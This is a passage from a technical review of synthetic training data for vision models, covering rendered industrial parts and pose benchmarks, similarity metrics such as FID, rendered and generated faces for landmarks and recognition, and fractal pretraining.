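Factories usually have an exact 3D model of each part they make, often before the part exists. A program can therefore render the part with the right shape and size, whereas in street scenes a few modelled trains had to represent all real ones. The generator's designer still has to guess how the part will look under real lamps, what will lie around it and how the camera will record it. Experiments on such objects provide the best evidence that better rendering helps, and also show how much a few photographs can add.

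### Scoring boxes and poses

A detector gives each box it draws a class and a confidence. To compute average precision (AP), the score used for cars in street scenes, the tester goes through the boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct one, notes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Suppose a picture shows four screws and the detector draws four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. The precision at those boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed screw counts as zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on a scale of 100.

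Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over all classes. For mAP@50, a detection counts as correct only if the predicted box has an intersection over union of at least 50% with the true box. For mAP@75, the threshold is 75%. mAP@50:95 is the average over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%.

A robot that has to grip a part also needs its pose, which consists of a rotation and a position with three numbers each. The main competition in pose estimation is the BOP challenge (Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation). One of the three errors it uses, as Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020), in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*, define it, is

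e = min_S max_x ‖P̂x − P̄Sx‖

Here P̂ is the predicted pose, P̄ is the true pose and x runs over the points of the 3D model. S runs over the rotations that leave the object looking the same, so turning a plain bowl on its axis adds no error. The error is the distance between the predicted and true positions of the worst-placed point. If the error is 1.2 centimetres for a part 10 centimetres across, the pose passes at eight of the ten limits, which run from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter. Average recall (AR) is the share of objects that pass, averaged over the limits and the three kinds of error.

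### Pasted objects and rendered rooms

For years, researchers trained detectors on "render and paste" images, made by drawing an object with simple shading and placing it on a random photograph. In *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection*, Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues (2019) compared these with images rendered by fully simulating light. They prepared six detailed indoor scenes, dropped the objects onto tables, chairs and shelves in a physics simulation, and rendered the result by ray tracing. For the pasted version, they drew the same objects from the same camera positions and placed them over photographs of rooms.

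They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on each kind of image, with two different base networks, and tested it on two sets of real photographs. LineMod-Occluded shows eight objects that partly hide one another, and Rutgers APC shows 14 products on a cluttered warehouse shelf. The scores are mAP@75.

| Training images | LineMod, Inception-ResNet | LineMod, ResNet-101 | Shelf, Inception-ResNet | Shelf, ResNet-101 |
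|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted on photographs | 44.7 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Rendered scenes, low quality | 49.8 | 44.6 | 72.9 | 65.1 |
| Rendered scenes, high quality | 55.9 | 49.9 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| High quality, but in the wrong room | – | – | 58.7 | 51.6 |

High-quality rendering beat pasting in all four comparisons, by 5 to 24 points. The objects had the same poses in both versions, so physical placement alone can't explain the difference. But lighting, materials and background all changed together, and a pasted object doesn't touch anything or cast a shadow on the surface beneath it.

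The two quality settings isolate the effect of rendering much better because they show the same scenes from the same cameras. The experiments on depth and street scenes had no such comparison. Higher quality added 5 to 6 points on LineMod, but on the shelf it raised the score by 3 points with one network and lowered it by 1 point with the other. Hodaň and colleagues explain that the shelf has simple lighting and mostly matt surfaces, so even a low-quality render looks clean.

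An image took 12 minutes to render at high quality and 15 seconds at low quality. Extra quickly rendered rooms were more useful in stereo matching, but this experiment doesn't show whether 48 times as many quickly rendered images would have been more useful here.

Surroundings mattered more than render quality. Rendering the shelf products in a different furnished room lowered the score by 13 points with one network and 17 with the other. With ResNet-101, careful light simulation in that room did slightly worse than pasting. The two rooms also differ in lighting and in how they hide the objects, so "surroundings" here includes those factors too.

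### BlenderProc and the BOP challenge

Neural networks did poorly in the early BOP challenges. The winner in 2017 and 2019 compared pairs of points measured by a depth sensor with pairs on the 3D model, and needed no training images. The organisers suspected that pasted training images were holding the networks back. In 2020 they gave every team 350,000 images from BlenderProc, an open-source program that generates scenes and renders them in Blender.

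The BlenderProc recipe requires much less work than building furnished rooms, and each image takes 1 to 3 seconds. The program drops objects into an empty cube, where they settle into shallow piles with distractors from other datasets. It gives the walls a random material and lights the scene from the ceiling and from one random point. It also randomizes how shiny, rough and metallic each object is, because 3D models rarely include accurate values for these properties. The images therefore combine realistic light and resting positions with mild domain randomization of the room and materials.

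That year's winner, CosyPose, uses a detector to find each object and further networks to estimate its pose. The organisers trained its colour-only version on different images and measured average recall on three real datasets. T-LESS contains 30 industrial parts without surface texture.

| Images for the detector | Images for the pose networks | T-LESS | TUD-L | YCB-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderProc and real | BlenderProc and real | 72.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
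| BlenderProc | BlenderProc | 64.0 | 68.5 | 57.4 |
| BlenderProc | Pasted, random textures | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| BlenderProc | Pasted, plain | 16.1 | 60.4 | 44.9 |
| Pasted, random textures | Pasted, random textures | 45.3 | 42.4 | 25.7 |
| Pasted, plain | Pasted, plain | 6.1 | 49.5 | 26.5 |

The plain pasted images show the objects in the same poses as the BlenderProc images, yet models trained on them score 19 to 58 points lower. Hodaň and colleagues attribute the gap to ray tracing, physically based materials and the way objects sit in their surroundings, but the experiment changed all three at once.

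Much of the largest difference, on T-LESS, comes from texture. In the first, plain pasted set, the parts were random shades of grey. A second pasted set gave them random textures instead, and the score rose from 6.1 to 45.3, closing about two thirds of the gap to BlenderProc's 64.0. The second set was also 20 times as large and had mostly artificial backgrounds, so texture may not explain all of the gain. On the other two datasets, where objects kept their own colours, scores were no higher with the second set than with the first.

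Finding the objects required more realism than estimating their poses. With a detector trained on BlenderProc images, pose networks trained on the second pasted set scored only 4 points lower on T-LESS and 1 point higher on YCB-V, but 10 points lower on TUD-L. Training the detector on pasted images as well lowered scores by another 15 to 33 points. Once a box contains the right object, estimating its pose is closer to matching, which would be consistent with optical flow's modest need for realism.

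In 2020, real training images still raised the colour-only score by an average of 16 points on these three datasets. By 2022 the gain had shrunk. *BOP Challenge 2022 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (Sundermeyer, Hodaň and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best method, GDRNPP, scored 82.7 with BlenderProc images alone and 83.7 with real images added. That one-point difference is an average over seven datasets, four of which have no real training images. On the other three, real images added 2.5 points on average.

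GDRNPP also used depth measurements, which probably compensate for some faults in the rendered colours. Training with real images raised the score of its colour-only version by an average of 6 points on the same three datasets, with a gain of 11 on YCB-V and a loss of 1 on T-LESS. Better networks and training methods account for most of the progress since 2020, as they did for street scenes, where the game images stayed the same.

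The challenge has since moved on to objects that a method has never seen in training. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a system receives a new 3D model and has five minutes to prepare for it. For general training, the organisers supply two million BlenderProc images of more than 50,000 other objects. The best method scored 82.1 in pose estimation, close to the 85.6 that the best 2023 method scored on familiar objects. The corresponding detection scores were 52.0 on new objects and 79.8 on familiar ones, so finding the object is again the harder part. Newer datasets in the benchmark cover industrial uses such as picking parts from bins (*IndustryShapes*, 2026).

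### What helps once the light is realistic

Ray tracing now takes little enough compute that designers can use it by default and study the other design choices. Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) did so in *SynthRender and I-AsSET* with SynthRender, a generator built on BlenderProc. Their test set, I-AsSET, has 508 photographs of 32 kinds of small parts, such as washers, screws and pneumatic fittings, some of which differ only in size. They trained each version of the detector six times and averaged the results, so small differences are more reliable here than in most of the earlier ablations.

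They began with objects at random positions in the air and added one feature at a time. Letting the objects fall and settle helped more than coloured lights and a new way of sampling brightness combined. Removing it from the finished generator also did more harm than removing any other feature. In stereo matching, by contrast, floating objects nearly halved the error on real rooms. A stereo network can learn as much from matching the underside of a floating chair as from matching its seat, but a detector may gain more from seeing parts as they lie and overlap on a table.

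The new brightness rule makes dim scenes more common. For scene number f out of N, the total light is

E(f) = E_max · (f / (N − 1))^γ

With γ = 2, half of the scenes get at most a quarter of the maximum light, so fewer pictures are overexposed. On I-AsSET, this added little to the effect of coloured lights. Copying the real camera's lens geometry improved results further.

Random materials worked better than realistic ones. Detectors trained on parts with hand-made textures imitating the real surfaces reached an mAP@50 of 92.5, while random materials on the same shapes gave 95.1. The difference was larger for shapes scanned from real parts, where the scanned colours gave 86.6 and random materials gave 92.8. Scanned colours include shadows and highlights from the room where the scan was made, and these stay fixed to the part's surface however the program lights the scene.

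Replacing random surroundings with a 3D scan of the test environment did not improve the score, which went from 92.5 to 92.1. The warehouse shelf had a large effect in 2019, but a shelf hides and shades the products inside it, while the scanned surroundings mostly lie behind the parts. The scan may also have helped little because the generator already placed the camera at distances and heights typical of the test photographs.

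More images of the same kind hardly helped either. The last increase in the training set, to 3,200 images, raised mAP@50 from 94.9 to 95.1, less than a tenth of the gain from replacing hand-made textures.

Viewpoint had the largest effect on recognising paintings in museums. *SynGallery* hangs a catalogue picture of each painting in a generated room and renders it from five angles. Its main score resembles average precision, but ranks whole photographs rather than boxes by confidence.

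| Training images | Score | Correct, out of 148 visitors' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Five viewpoints, fixed room | 73.8 | 111 |
| Five viewpoints, varied rooms | 74.4 | 112 |
| The same at twice the resolution | 75.4 | 113 |
| Three viewpoints, varied rooms | 74.3 | 112 |
| Frontal view only, varied rooms | 68.6 | 104 |
| Real catalogue photographs | 67.2 | 104 |

Varying the room and doubling the resolution each gained only one photograph, while going from one viewpoint to three gained eight. But the frontal set is only a fifth the size of the full one, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate viewpoint. A cleaner test would train on the same small number of images spread over all five angles. Size is unlikely to explain everything, though, because cutting the full set by 40% to leave three viewpoints barely hurt performance.

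### Adding ten photographs

Generated images often work best alongside a few real ones. Sinha and colleagues describe tests on finding scratches on a glossy toy Ferrari, using images rendered from a 3D model of the car with randomly generated scratches. With photographs alone, accuracy collapsed when fewer than half of the real training images were used. With rendered images added, 10% of the photographs were enough to keep accuracy high, and half of them gave better results than the full real set alone. Rendered images alone did clearly worse than the full real set.

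The collapse shows that a small set of photographs is too little to train on, but it doesn't measure how much each photograph adds. The order of training made little difference. When all the photographs were available, training on renders first and then fine-tuning on photographs beat mixing the two by only 0.016 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers working on infant brain scans had avoided mixing because it generally lowers accuracy, but that problem did not appear here.

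Araya-Martinez and colleagues added even fewer photographs to their 4,000 synthetic images.

| Real images added | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random materials, mAP@50 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Hand-made textures, mAP@50 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Random materials, mAP@50:95 | 82.9 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Hand-made textures, mAP@50:95 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 90.1 |

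A single photograph helped about as much as replacing the hand-made textures. However, counting images understates the amount of labelled data, since most I-AsSET photographs show one or two examples of each of the 32 parts. Ten photographs could contain several hundred labelled objects.

*Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar mixture on laboratory photographs. The model outlines the wells of a plastic plate and the much smaller plaques, which are spots where a virus has killed cells. Training on 90 rendered images plus 10 photographs gave better results than training on any of the sets of 1,000 rendered images on three of four scores. On the fourth, precision for wells, the mixture reached 0.944 and the best synthetic set 0.956, a difference well within the variation between runs.

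Training on 100 photographs still gave better results on all four scores than training on the mixture of 10 photographs and 90 renders. The study included no model trained on the 10 photographs alone, so it can't show how much the renders contributed.

Real photographs can be less useful for training than renders. In *SynGallery*, replacing catalogue photographs with the same number of renders raised the score step by step, from 67.2 with no renders to 73.5 with only renders. The catalogue photographs come from a studio, while visitors photograph paintings from the side and under gallery lights. The renders were closer to those conditions in the ways that affected the score on this test.

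### Why so few photographs help

Hofmeijer and colleagues regard this as an open question. Their possible explanations are errors in modelling the sensor or scene, misleading cues that exist only in synthetic images, and a mismatch in the range of target appearances.

The evidence on sensors is mixed. Copying the camera's lens geometry helped on I-AsSET, but imitating noise and blur hurt performance in *SynGallery*. If the sensor were the main problem, photographs of unrelated objects taken with the same camera should help nearly as much as photographs of the parts. None of these studies tested this.

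Shortcuts explain the I-AsSET results better. A detector trained on hand-made textures can rely on surface details that the real parts lack, and random materials make those details useless. Real photographs should correct the same fault, so random materials should help less once photographs are added. As expected, random materials raised the strict score by 2.6 points without photographs, but hand-made textures scored slightly higher with ten photographs.

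Differences in class frequency can't explain much on I-AsSET, because the test set has about 615 examples of each part and the generator picks parts with equal probability. They could matter more in street scenes, where some classes are very rare.

Hofmeijer and colleagues also point to a detector's later layers, where Ljungqvist and colleagues found most of the difference between training on real and on synthetic images. The 2020 BOP experiment fits this account. Its detector's first ten layers were trained on real photographs and then kept fixed, but the detector still did badly after training on pasted images, so the damage must have been in the later layers.

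This shows where the problem is but not what causes it, since a shortcut and an unfamiliar arrangement of objects could both affect the later layers. Retraining only those layers on ten photographs, and then only the early layers, would test whether the problem's location explains why a few real images help.

### Do similarity scores predict accuracy?

If a score could tell in advance which renders will train a good model, designers could improve a generator without labelling any photographs. The usual candidate is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained on photographs turns every image into a list of features, and the method fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to each set of images. The distance between the real set r and the synthetic set s is

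FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, means of 5 and 2 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 give 9 + 1 = 10. A lower FID means the two sets are more similar.

Radoynova and colleagues rendered their plates at three levels of realism and compared FID with accuracy on real photographs. Their precision score is the number of correctly found objects divided by the sum of correctly found objects, missed objects and false detections.

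| Training set | FID | Score on wells | Score on plaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| High realism, 1,000 images | 103 | 0.956 | 0.228 |
| High realism, 100 images | 108 | 0.917 | 0.259 |
| Medium realism, 1,000 images | 146 | 0.212 | 0.263 |
| Medium realism, 100 images | 147 | 0.288 | 0.192 |
| Low realism, 1,000 images | 192 | 0.541 | 0.057 |
| Low realism, 100 images | 197 | 0.436 | 0.069 |
| 90 high-realism renders and 10 photographs | 94 | 0.944 | 0.328 |

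FID correctly ranks the high-realism sets best for wells, but it ranks the medium-realism sets above the low-realism ones, even though the low-realism sets scored about twice as high. Over the six purely synthetic sets, the rank correlation between a low FID and a high score is 0.49 for wells and 0.71 for plaques, but six sets are too few for either figure to be reliable. The mixture's low FID is also weak evidence, because adding real photographs to a set makes it more similar to real photographs whether or not they help training.

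Radoynova and colleagues also measured how closely the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels in the synthetic images resemble those in the photographs. This measure was consistent with the surprisingly good plaque results of the medium sets, but they used it only after seeing those results. The large medium set scored lower than the mixture despite being slightly closer to the photographs on this measure.

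In *SynGallery*, renders trained a better recogniser than catalogue pictures did, even though the renders were no closer to visitors' photographs as measured by the features of a general-purpose image model. Average similarity doesn't show whether a set contains the side views that visitors take.

Accuracy on held-out synthetic images is no better a guide to performance on photographs. On I-AsSET, the detector trained with random materials and the one trained with hand-made textures both scored 99.3 on their own synthetic images, but 95.1 and 92.5, respectively, on photographs.

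Radoynova and colleagues have released a tool that lets an AI agent change a scene's settings, render new images and measure them. An agent that chose settings by FID alone would replace the crude plates with the medium ones, and the score on wells would fall from 0.541 to 0.212. The tool can also train and test a model, so an agent with a few labelled photographs could measure accuracy directly.

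## Faces: landmarks transfer well, identity less so

Nobody has an exact 3D model of every face a camera will photograph, so a face generator has to invent people. Researchers at Microsoft built such a generator and used its renders as training data for marking points such as the corners of the eyes, and for telling whether two photographs show the same person. The renders worked about as well as real photographs for the first task and clearly worse for the second. An earlier paper, *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition* (2018), had also tried both tasks with renders from a 3D face model.

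### Inventing a person

Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Fake it till you make it*, start from an average face, a mesh of 7,667 points, and move each point k to

vₖ = tₖ + Σ βᵢ Sᵢₖ + Σ ψⱼ Eⱼₖ

Here t is the average face, the numbers β set the shape of the face, and ψ set the expression. Each S is a pattern of movement learned from 3D scans of 511 people, and each E is a pattern made by an artist. If one shape pattern moves the corner of the jaw outwards by 2 millimetres per unit, a face with β = 1.5 for that pattern has a jaw corner 3 millimetres further out than average. The program draws β from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the 511 people, so it can make any number of new face shapes, but all of them combine patterns found in those scans.

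Everything else comes from libraries. The researchers got 27,000 expressions by fitting the face model to photographs, and added an animated sequence with rarer ones such as puffed cheeks. The program takes skin from one of 200 scanned textures, because models that generate skin tend to lose wrinkles and pores. It adds one of 512 hairstyles, built strand by strand, and one of 30 outfits, sometimes with glasses, a hat or a mask. One of 448 recorded environments provides light and background. The program chooses all these independently, so it occasionally puts a beard on a feminine face.

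### Landmarks and parts of the face

The landmark task is to find 68 points on a face. The error is the average distance between predicted and labelled points, divided by the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. If the eye corners are 100 pixels apart and the predictions miss by 3 pixels on average, the error is 3%.

Wood and colleagues trained one network on 100,000 renders and another on the training photographs of 300W, a benchmark of real faces, then tested both on other photographs from 300W. The last column gives the share of photographs on which the error exceeded 10%, in a separate set of 600.

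| Training data | Common photographs | Challenging photographs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 3.37% | 5.77% | 1.17% |
| Renders | 3.09% | 4.86% | 0.50% |
| Renders without clothing | 3.20% | 5.09% | 1.00% |
| Renders without hair or clothing | 3.36% | 5.37% | 2.17% |
| Renders, random changes to appearance only | 3.93% | 6.80% | 1.83% |
| Renders, no random changes | 4.25% | 7.87% | 4.00% |
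| Renders, no label adaptation | 5.61% | 8.43% | 4.67% |
| Real photographs, no label adaptation | 3.44% | 5.71% | 1.17% |

Training on renders gave lower errors than training on photographs from the same collection as the test images. Part of this advantage may come from the larger number of renders, since 300W has far fewer than 100,000 training photographs. The best specialised method trained on real images had even lower errors, at 2.72% and 4.52%.

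As in optical flow, random changes to the training images, such as blur, noise and rotation, mattered more than the contents of the scene. Wood and colleagues take the effect of hair and clothing as a sign that realism helps. But hair hides ears and eyebrows, so removing it makes the images less realistic and also removes examples of hidden landmarks.

Results were similar for face parsing, which assigns each pixel to a part such as the nose or upper lip. On Helen, a benchmark with 2,000 training photographs, a model trained on renders scored 92.0 out of 100, and one trained on the photographs scored 91.6. On LaPa, which has 18,176 training photographs, the model trained on renders scored lower, at 90.1 compared with 90.9.

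### Labels that follow a different rule

The largest effect in the landmark table comes from how the landmarks are labelled, not how the images look. In the generator, a jaw landmark is a fixed point on the mesh. When the head turns, the cheek hides the far side of the jaw, and the landmark's position in the image falls inside the outline of the face. Human annotators can't see that point, so they mark the visible outline instead.

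Each answer is correct under its own rule. The shift is therefore in the labels, p(y | x), rather than the images, p(x), so better rendering would not reduce it.

Wood and colleagues dealt with this with label adaptation. A small second network receives the 68 predicted points, without the image, and moves them to where 300W's annotators would have put them. This cut the error on common photographs from 5.61% to 3.09%. The same step barely changed the results of the network trained on real photographs, which had already learned the annotators' rule.

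The second network must be trained on hand-labelled photographs, so the claim to use "synthetic data alone" applies only to the first. The second network could also hide real failures of transfer. If a flaw in the renders made the first network place every mouth slightly too low in photographs, the second would learn to move mouths up. The improvement of 2.5 percentage points is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of the labelling rule.

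Anyone who doesn't have to match an existing benchmark can skip this step and use the generator's rule. Wood and colleagues also trained a network to find 679 landmarks, which no person could mark consistently, but they show the results only in example pictures.

### Depth and outlines of whole people

Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025), in *DAViD*, extended this line of work to upper and full bodies. They rendered 300,000 images and trained models to estimate relative depth and surface direction, and to produce a soft mask that separates a person from the background. They mainly compared these models with Sapiens, a family of models trained on 300 million real photographs and then fine-tuned on 500,000 synthetic images. Both sets of models therefore get their depth labels from renders. The tests below use real recordings.

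| Model | Parameters | Depth error, faces | Depth error, full bodies | Surface direction error, faces | Surface direction error, full bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAViD, large | 0.34 billion | 0.140 | 0.334 | 17.2° | 14.6° |
| Sapiens, small | 0.34 billion | 0.179 | 0.690 | 18.9° | 15.7° |
| Sapiens, large | 2.16 billion | 0.158 | 0.266 | 16.0° | 11.5° |

Saleh and colleagues describe their models as on a par with the large Sapiens model. That is fair for depth, but the large Sapiens had lower errors for surface direction on all four of their tests. They point out that the reference labels, reconstructed from many cameras, lack wrinkles and other fine detail that their model predicts, but blurring its predictions to remove such detail reduced the error by less than 0.1 degrees. Their model had the lowest mask error on both benchmarks. On one, its error was 5.85, against 13.94 for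 the next best method.

They also trained the same depth model on renders of scanned people instead of invented ones. The average error was 0.253 with invented people, 0.278 with one collection of scans and 0.495 with another. Scans record real bodies, but they capture hair as a coarse lump, so the depth labels for hair are coarse too.

Some failures come from content missing from the training data. The model that predicts surface direction can mistake a tattoo for a change in the skin's shape. When an adult's hand holds a baby, the depth model places the hand much too close to the camera, presumably because it learned that hands are smaller than faces.

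### Recognising who it is

A face recognition network turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), typically 512 of them. It accepts two images as the same person if the lists point in nearly the same direction:

cos(f(x₁), f(x₂)) > t

Face recognition training moves the network's representations of the same person's images closer together and those of different people further apart. The test uses people who weren't in the training data, so the network has to learn what distinguishes people in general.

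Bae, Hewitt and colleagues (2022) used Microsoft's generator to render *DigiFace-1M*, a dataset of 1.22 million images of 110,000 invented people. They define a person as a combination of face shape, skin texture, eye colour and hairstyle. The program keeps these fixed for each person and varies pose, expression, accessories, light and camera. It can simulate ageing only by changing the colour and thickness of the hair.

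The table shows how often networks of the same design correctly judged pairs of real photographs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Main difficulty | Renders only | Renders, then 120,000 photographs | 5.8 million photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary web photographs | 96.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| CFP-FP | Front view against profile | 89.8% | 95.9% | 98.5% |
| CPLFW | Different poses | 82.2% | 89.5% | 93.5% |
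| CALFW | Years between photographs | 82.6% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AgeDB | Years between photographs | 81.1% | 91.6% | 98.1% |
| Average | | 86.4% | 93.6% | 97.2% |

With renders alone, the gap was widest on AgeDB, at 17 points. Ageing doesn't explain all of the gap, since the average without AgeDB and CALFW was still 89.4% against 97.3%. With 120,000 photographs added, the network was wrong on an average of 6.4% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for the network trained on 5.8 million photographs. Bae and colleagues nonetheless call the results comparable to training on millions.

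Average accuracy in a smaller experiment was 71.2% without random changes to the renders. Blur, noise, compression and colour changes raised it to 80.4%, and warping the images raised it to 82.1%. Bae and colleagues tested the changes to appearance together, so some of them may have made results worse, as camera flaws did in *SynGallery*.

They also changed what the renders contained. Using only near-frontal views lowered accuracy on CFP-FP from 82.0% to 67.2% but barely changed it on AgeDB. Varying accessories and hair colour raised accuracy on AgeDB from 73.1% to 76.4%.

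Fine-tuning on photographs of just 2,000 real people, with 20 of each, raised average accuracy from 85.3% to 92.7%, though with a slightly different network. Errors roughly halved on the two ageing tests. They also roughly halved on CFP-FP and fell by four fifths on LFW, so the photographs must have supplied more than examples of ageing.

### Why position is easier than identity

A generator can compute a landmark's position from the mesh and the camera. The label is correct even if no real person looks like the generated face, because even an oddly shaped nose has a tip. A photograph also contains most of the information the network needs to find the landmark, much as two frames of a flying chair contain the evidence needed to match points between them.

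An identity label carries much less information than a landmark label. It is an arbitrary number, and the generator's author decides which changes to an image leave it the same. If the generator shows each identity under different lighting but always at the same age, the network learns to ignore lighting but isn't trained to ignore age.

The differences between people are also hard to simulate. Bae and colleagues took skin textures from 208 scans, so about 530 synthetic people share each texture, and freckles or scars don't distinguish them. A network trained on these faces might learn to ignore such details in real people. Raising the number of textures from 50 to 200 brought no consistent gain, which is some evidence against this concern, but that experiment used only 1,200 synthetic people, and the network received each face at 112 × 112 pixels, too coarse for much skin detail.

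### Rendered faces and faces from generative models

Most recent synthetic faces for recognition come from generative AI models trained on real photographs. In 2022, rendered faces were the better training data. Recognition models trained on 500,000 images averaged 83.5% accuracy with DigiFace, a rendered set, and 74.8% with SynFace, a set from an early generative model. Newer generative models have since produced better training data than renders.

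Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, trained the same network on each of the sets below. The first score is the average over the five tests above. The second is the share of true matches the network accepts on IJB-C, a harder benchmark, when it may wrongly accept only one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

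| Training set | Real faces behind it | Five tests | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiFace, rendered | 511 scans, with consent | 79.4% | 41.2% |
| Vec2Face, generative | 1 million photographs | 92.7% | 56.2% |
| DCFace, generative | CASIA-WebFace | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Arc2Face, generative | About 43 million photographs | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CASIA-WebFace, real | 490,000 photographs | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| WebFace4M, real | 4 million photographs | 97.3% | 96.7% |

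DigiFace did worse here than in its creators' tests, probably in part because Vidal and colleagues applied general-purpose random changes to the images instead of the ones designed for DigiFace. But the gap on IJB-C is far too large for that to be the main cause.

Face datasets made with generative models retain only some of the information in the real photographs those models learned from. Training on DCFace gave lower scores than training on CASIA-WebFace, the photographs its generator had learned from. Arc2Face relied on about ten times as many photographs as WebFace4M contains, but training on its images still gave lower scores than training on WebFace4M.

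DigiFace did much better on TinyFace, a test of very low-resolution images. The network trained on DigiFace ranked the right person first 55.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for CASIA-WebFace and 53.9% for DCFace. When a face covers only a few pixels, the fine differences that the renders lack may be invisible anyway.

Competitions with different rules reached different results. *SDFR* (2024) barred real data with labelled identities, which ruled out DCFace. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), the winners used 1.7 million images and barely improved on an earlier method that used 500,000. The FRCSyn challenges allowed DCFace. Mixtures of real and synthetic faces did best in the first edition, and in the second some teams using synthetic faces got better results than training on real faces did.

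As of July 2026, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) lists four generative datasets that reportedly match or exceed real faces as training data. One of them, Vec2Face, was 30 points behind CASIA-WebFace on IJB-C in the comparison above, so whether generated faces match real ones depends heavily on the test. *SteerFace* (2026) reports that generated faces still commonly differ from real ones in overall look, and that this lowers recognition accuracy.

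### Balanced populations and unequal errors

About 84.5% of the faces in CASIA-WebFace are Caucasian. A generator could produce equal numbers from every group, but it is less clear whether that would make recognition equally accurate for each. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) found that models trained on synthetic faces favoured Caucasian faces. On one benchmark, their performance varied more across groups than that of a model trained on real faces, though results on another were more favourable. A survey, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), credits the synthetic data in the FRCSyn challenges with reducing demographic bias.

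The rendered sets provide little evidence on whether synthetic data reduces bias. Bae and colleagues argue that control over skin colour and lighting can reduce it, but they don't break down their accuracy by group. Saleh and colleagues say that control over the data helps them correct unfairness when they find it, but they give no error rates.

In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) used generative models to produce faces balanced by age, race and gender, as judged by a classifier. On a measure where 0 means equal numbers, their faces scored 0.048, while FFHQ, a common set of real faces, scored 0.449. The score doesn't measure how accurate a recogniser trained on the generated faces would be for each group.

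Balancing the number of faces in each group also doesn't make the groups equally varied. Karpukhin and colleagues found that their near-duplicate faces were concentrated in combinations of age and race that were rare in the real training photographs. Filtering out near-duplicates and flawed images made the ages less balanced. A renderer would have the same problem if its scans included only a few people from some group.

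### How far the privacy argument goes

Large face datasets usually consist of photographs taken from the web without consent, and their owners have withdrawn several, including MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, after criticism. DigiFace's face shapes and skin come from people who agreed to be scanned, which is its clearest advantage over generative models. It is unclear whether that consent covers the photographs used for the 27,000 expressions. Bae and colleagues added real faces to represent photographs taken with consent, but the 2,000 people in their fine-tuning experiment came from CASIA-WebFace, which was also collected from the web.

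Makers of generative datasets can check whether their faces copy real people. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how far each new identity lies from the nearest one in their training set, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average distance was 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a simple method that blends real identities. A few identities could still be close copies, since these are only averages. The researchers also compared the new identities only with the roughly 50,000 faces used to train their identity sampler, while Arc2Face, which generated the images, was trained on millions more.

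Training without real faces doesn't protect the people the finished system identifies. Developers still need real faces to measure accuracy, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider the privacy problem "only half solved".

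## Fractals, noise and shader programs: training without scenes

Most of the generators described so far draw recognisable things such as chairs, streets or faces. Random polygons were enough to train networks to estimate optical flow, but that is mainly a matching task. Several groups have tested whether abstract images can also help a network recognise objects.

A network trained only on fractals, noise or shader images can't name anything in a photograph, because none of its training labels refers to a real object. At best it learns general features, which are numbers computed from an image that are useful for many tasks. Researchers can test these features by keeping the network fixed and training a linear classifier on them, or by fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network. Both tests use labelled photographs, often from ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in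 1,000 categories, so "training without real images" describes only how the network got its features before the test. The linear classifier is the stricter test, because fine-tuning lets the network replace what it learned earlier, which makes differences between the original training sets harder to see.

### One formula, one class

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, built FractalDB, a million pictures of fractals. Each fractal comes from two to eight rules for moving a dot. Rule i moves a dot at x to

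wᵢ(x) = Aᵢx + bᵢ

which is the same kind of affine map that moves the flying chairs. The program picks a rule at random, moves the dot, marks where it lands and repeats this many thousands of times. If there are three rules and each moves the dot halfway to a different corner of a triangle, the marks form a triangle with triangular holes at every scale. FractalDB draws the numbers in A and b at random, and some of the resulting shapes look like leaves.

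Each set of rules defines one class. The program varies the pictures within a class by slightly changing the numbers in its rules, and the network learns to tell which set of rules produced a picture. Kataoka and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on real images. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Starting point | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | ImageNet |
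|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7 | 58.9 | 1.1 | 76.1 |
| FractalDB, 1,000 formulas | 75.7 | 58.9 | 20.9 | 70.3 |
| FractalDB, 10,000 formulas | 77.3 | 73.6 | 29.2 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 84.6 | 85.8 | 17.5 | – |

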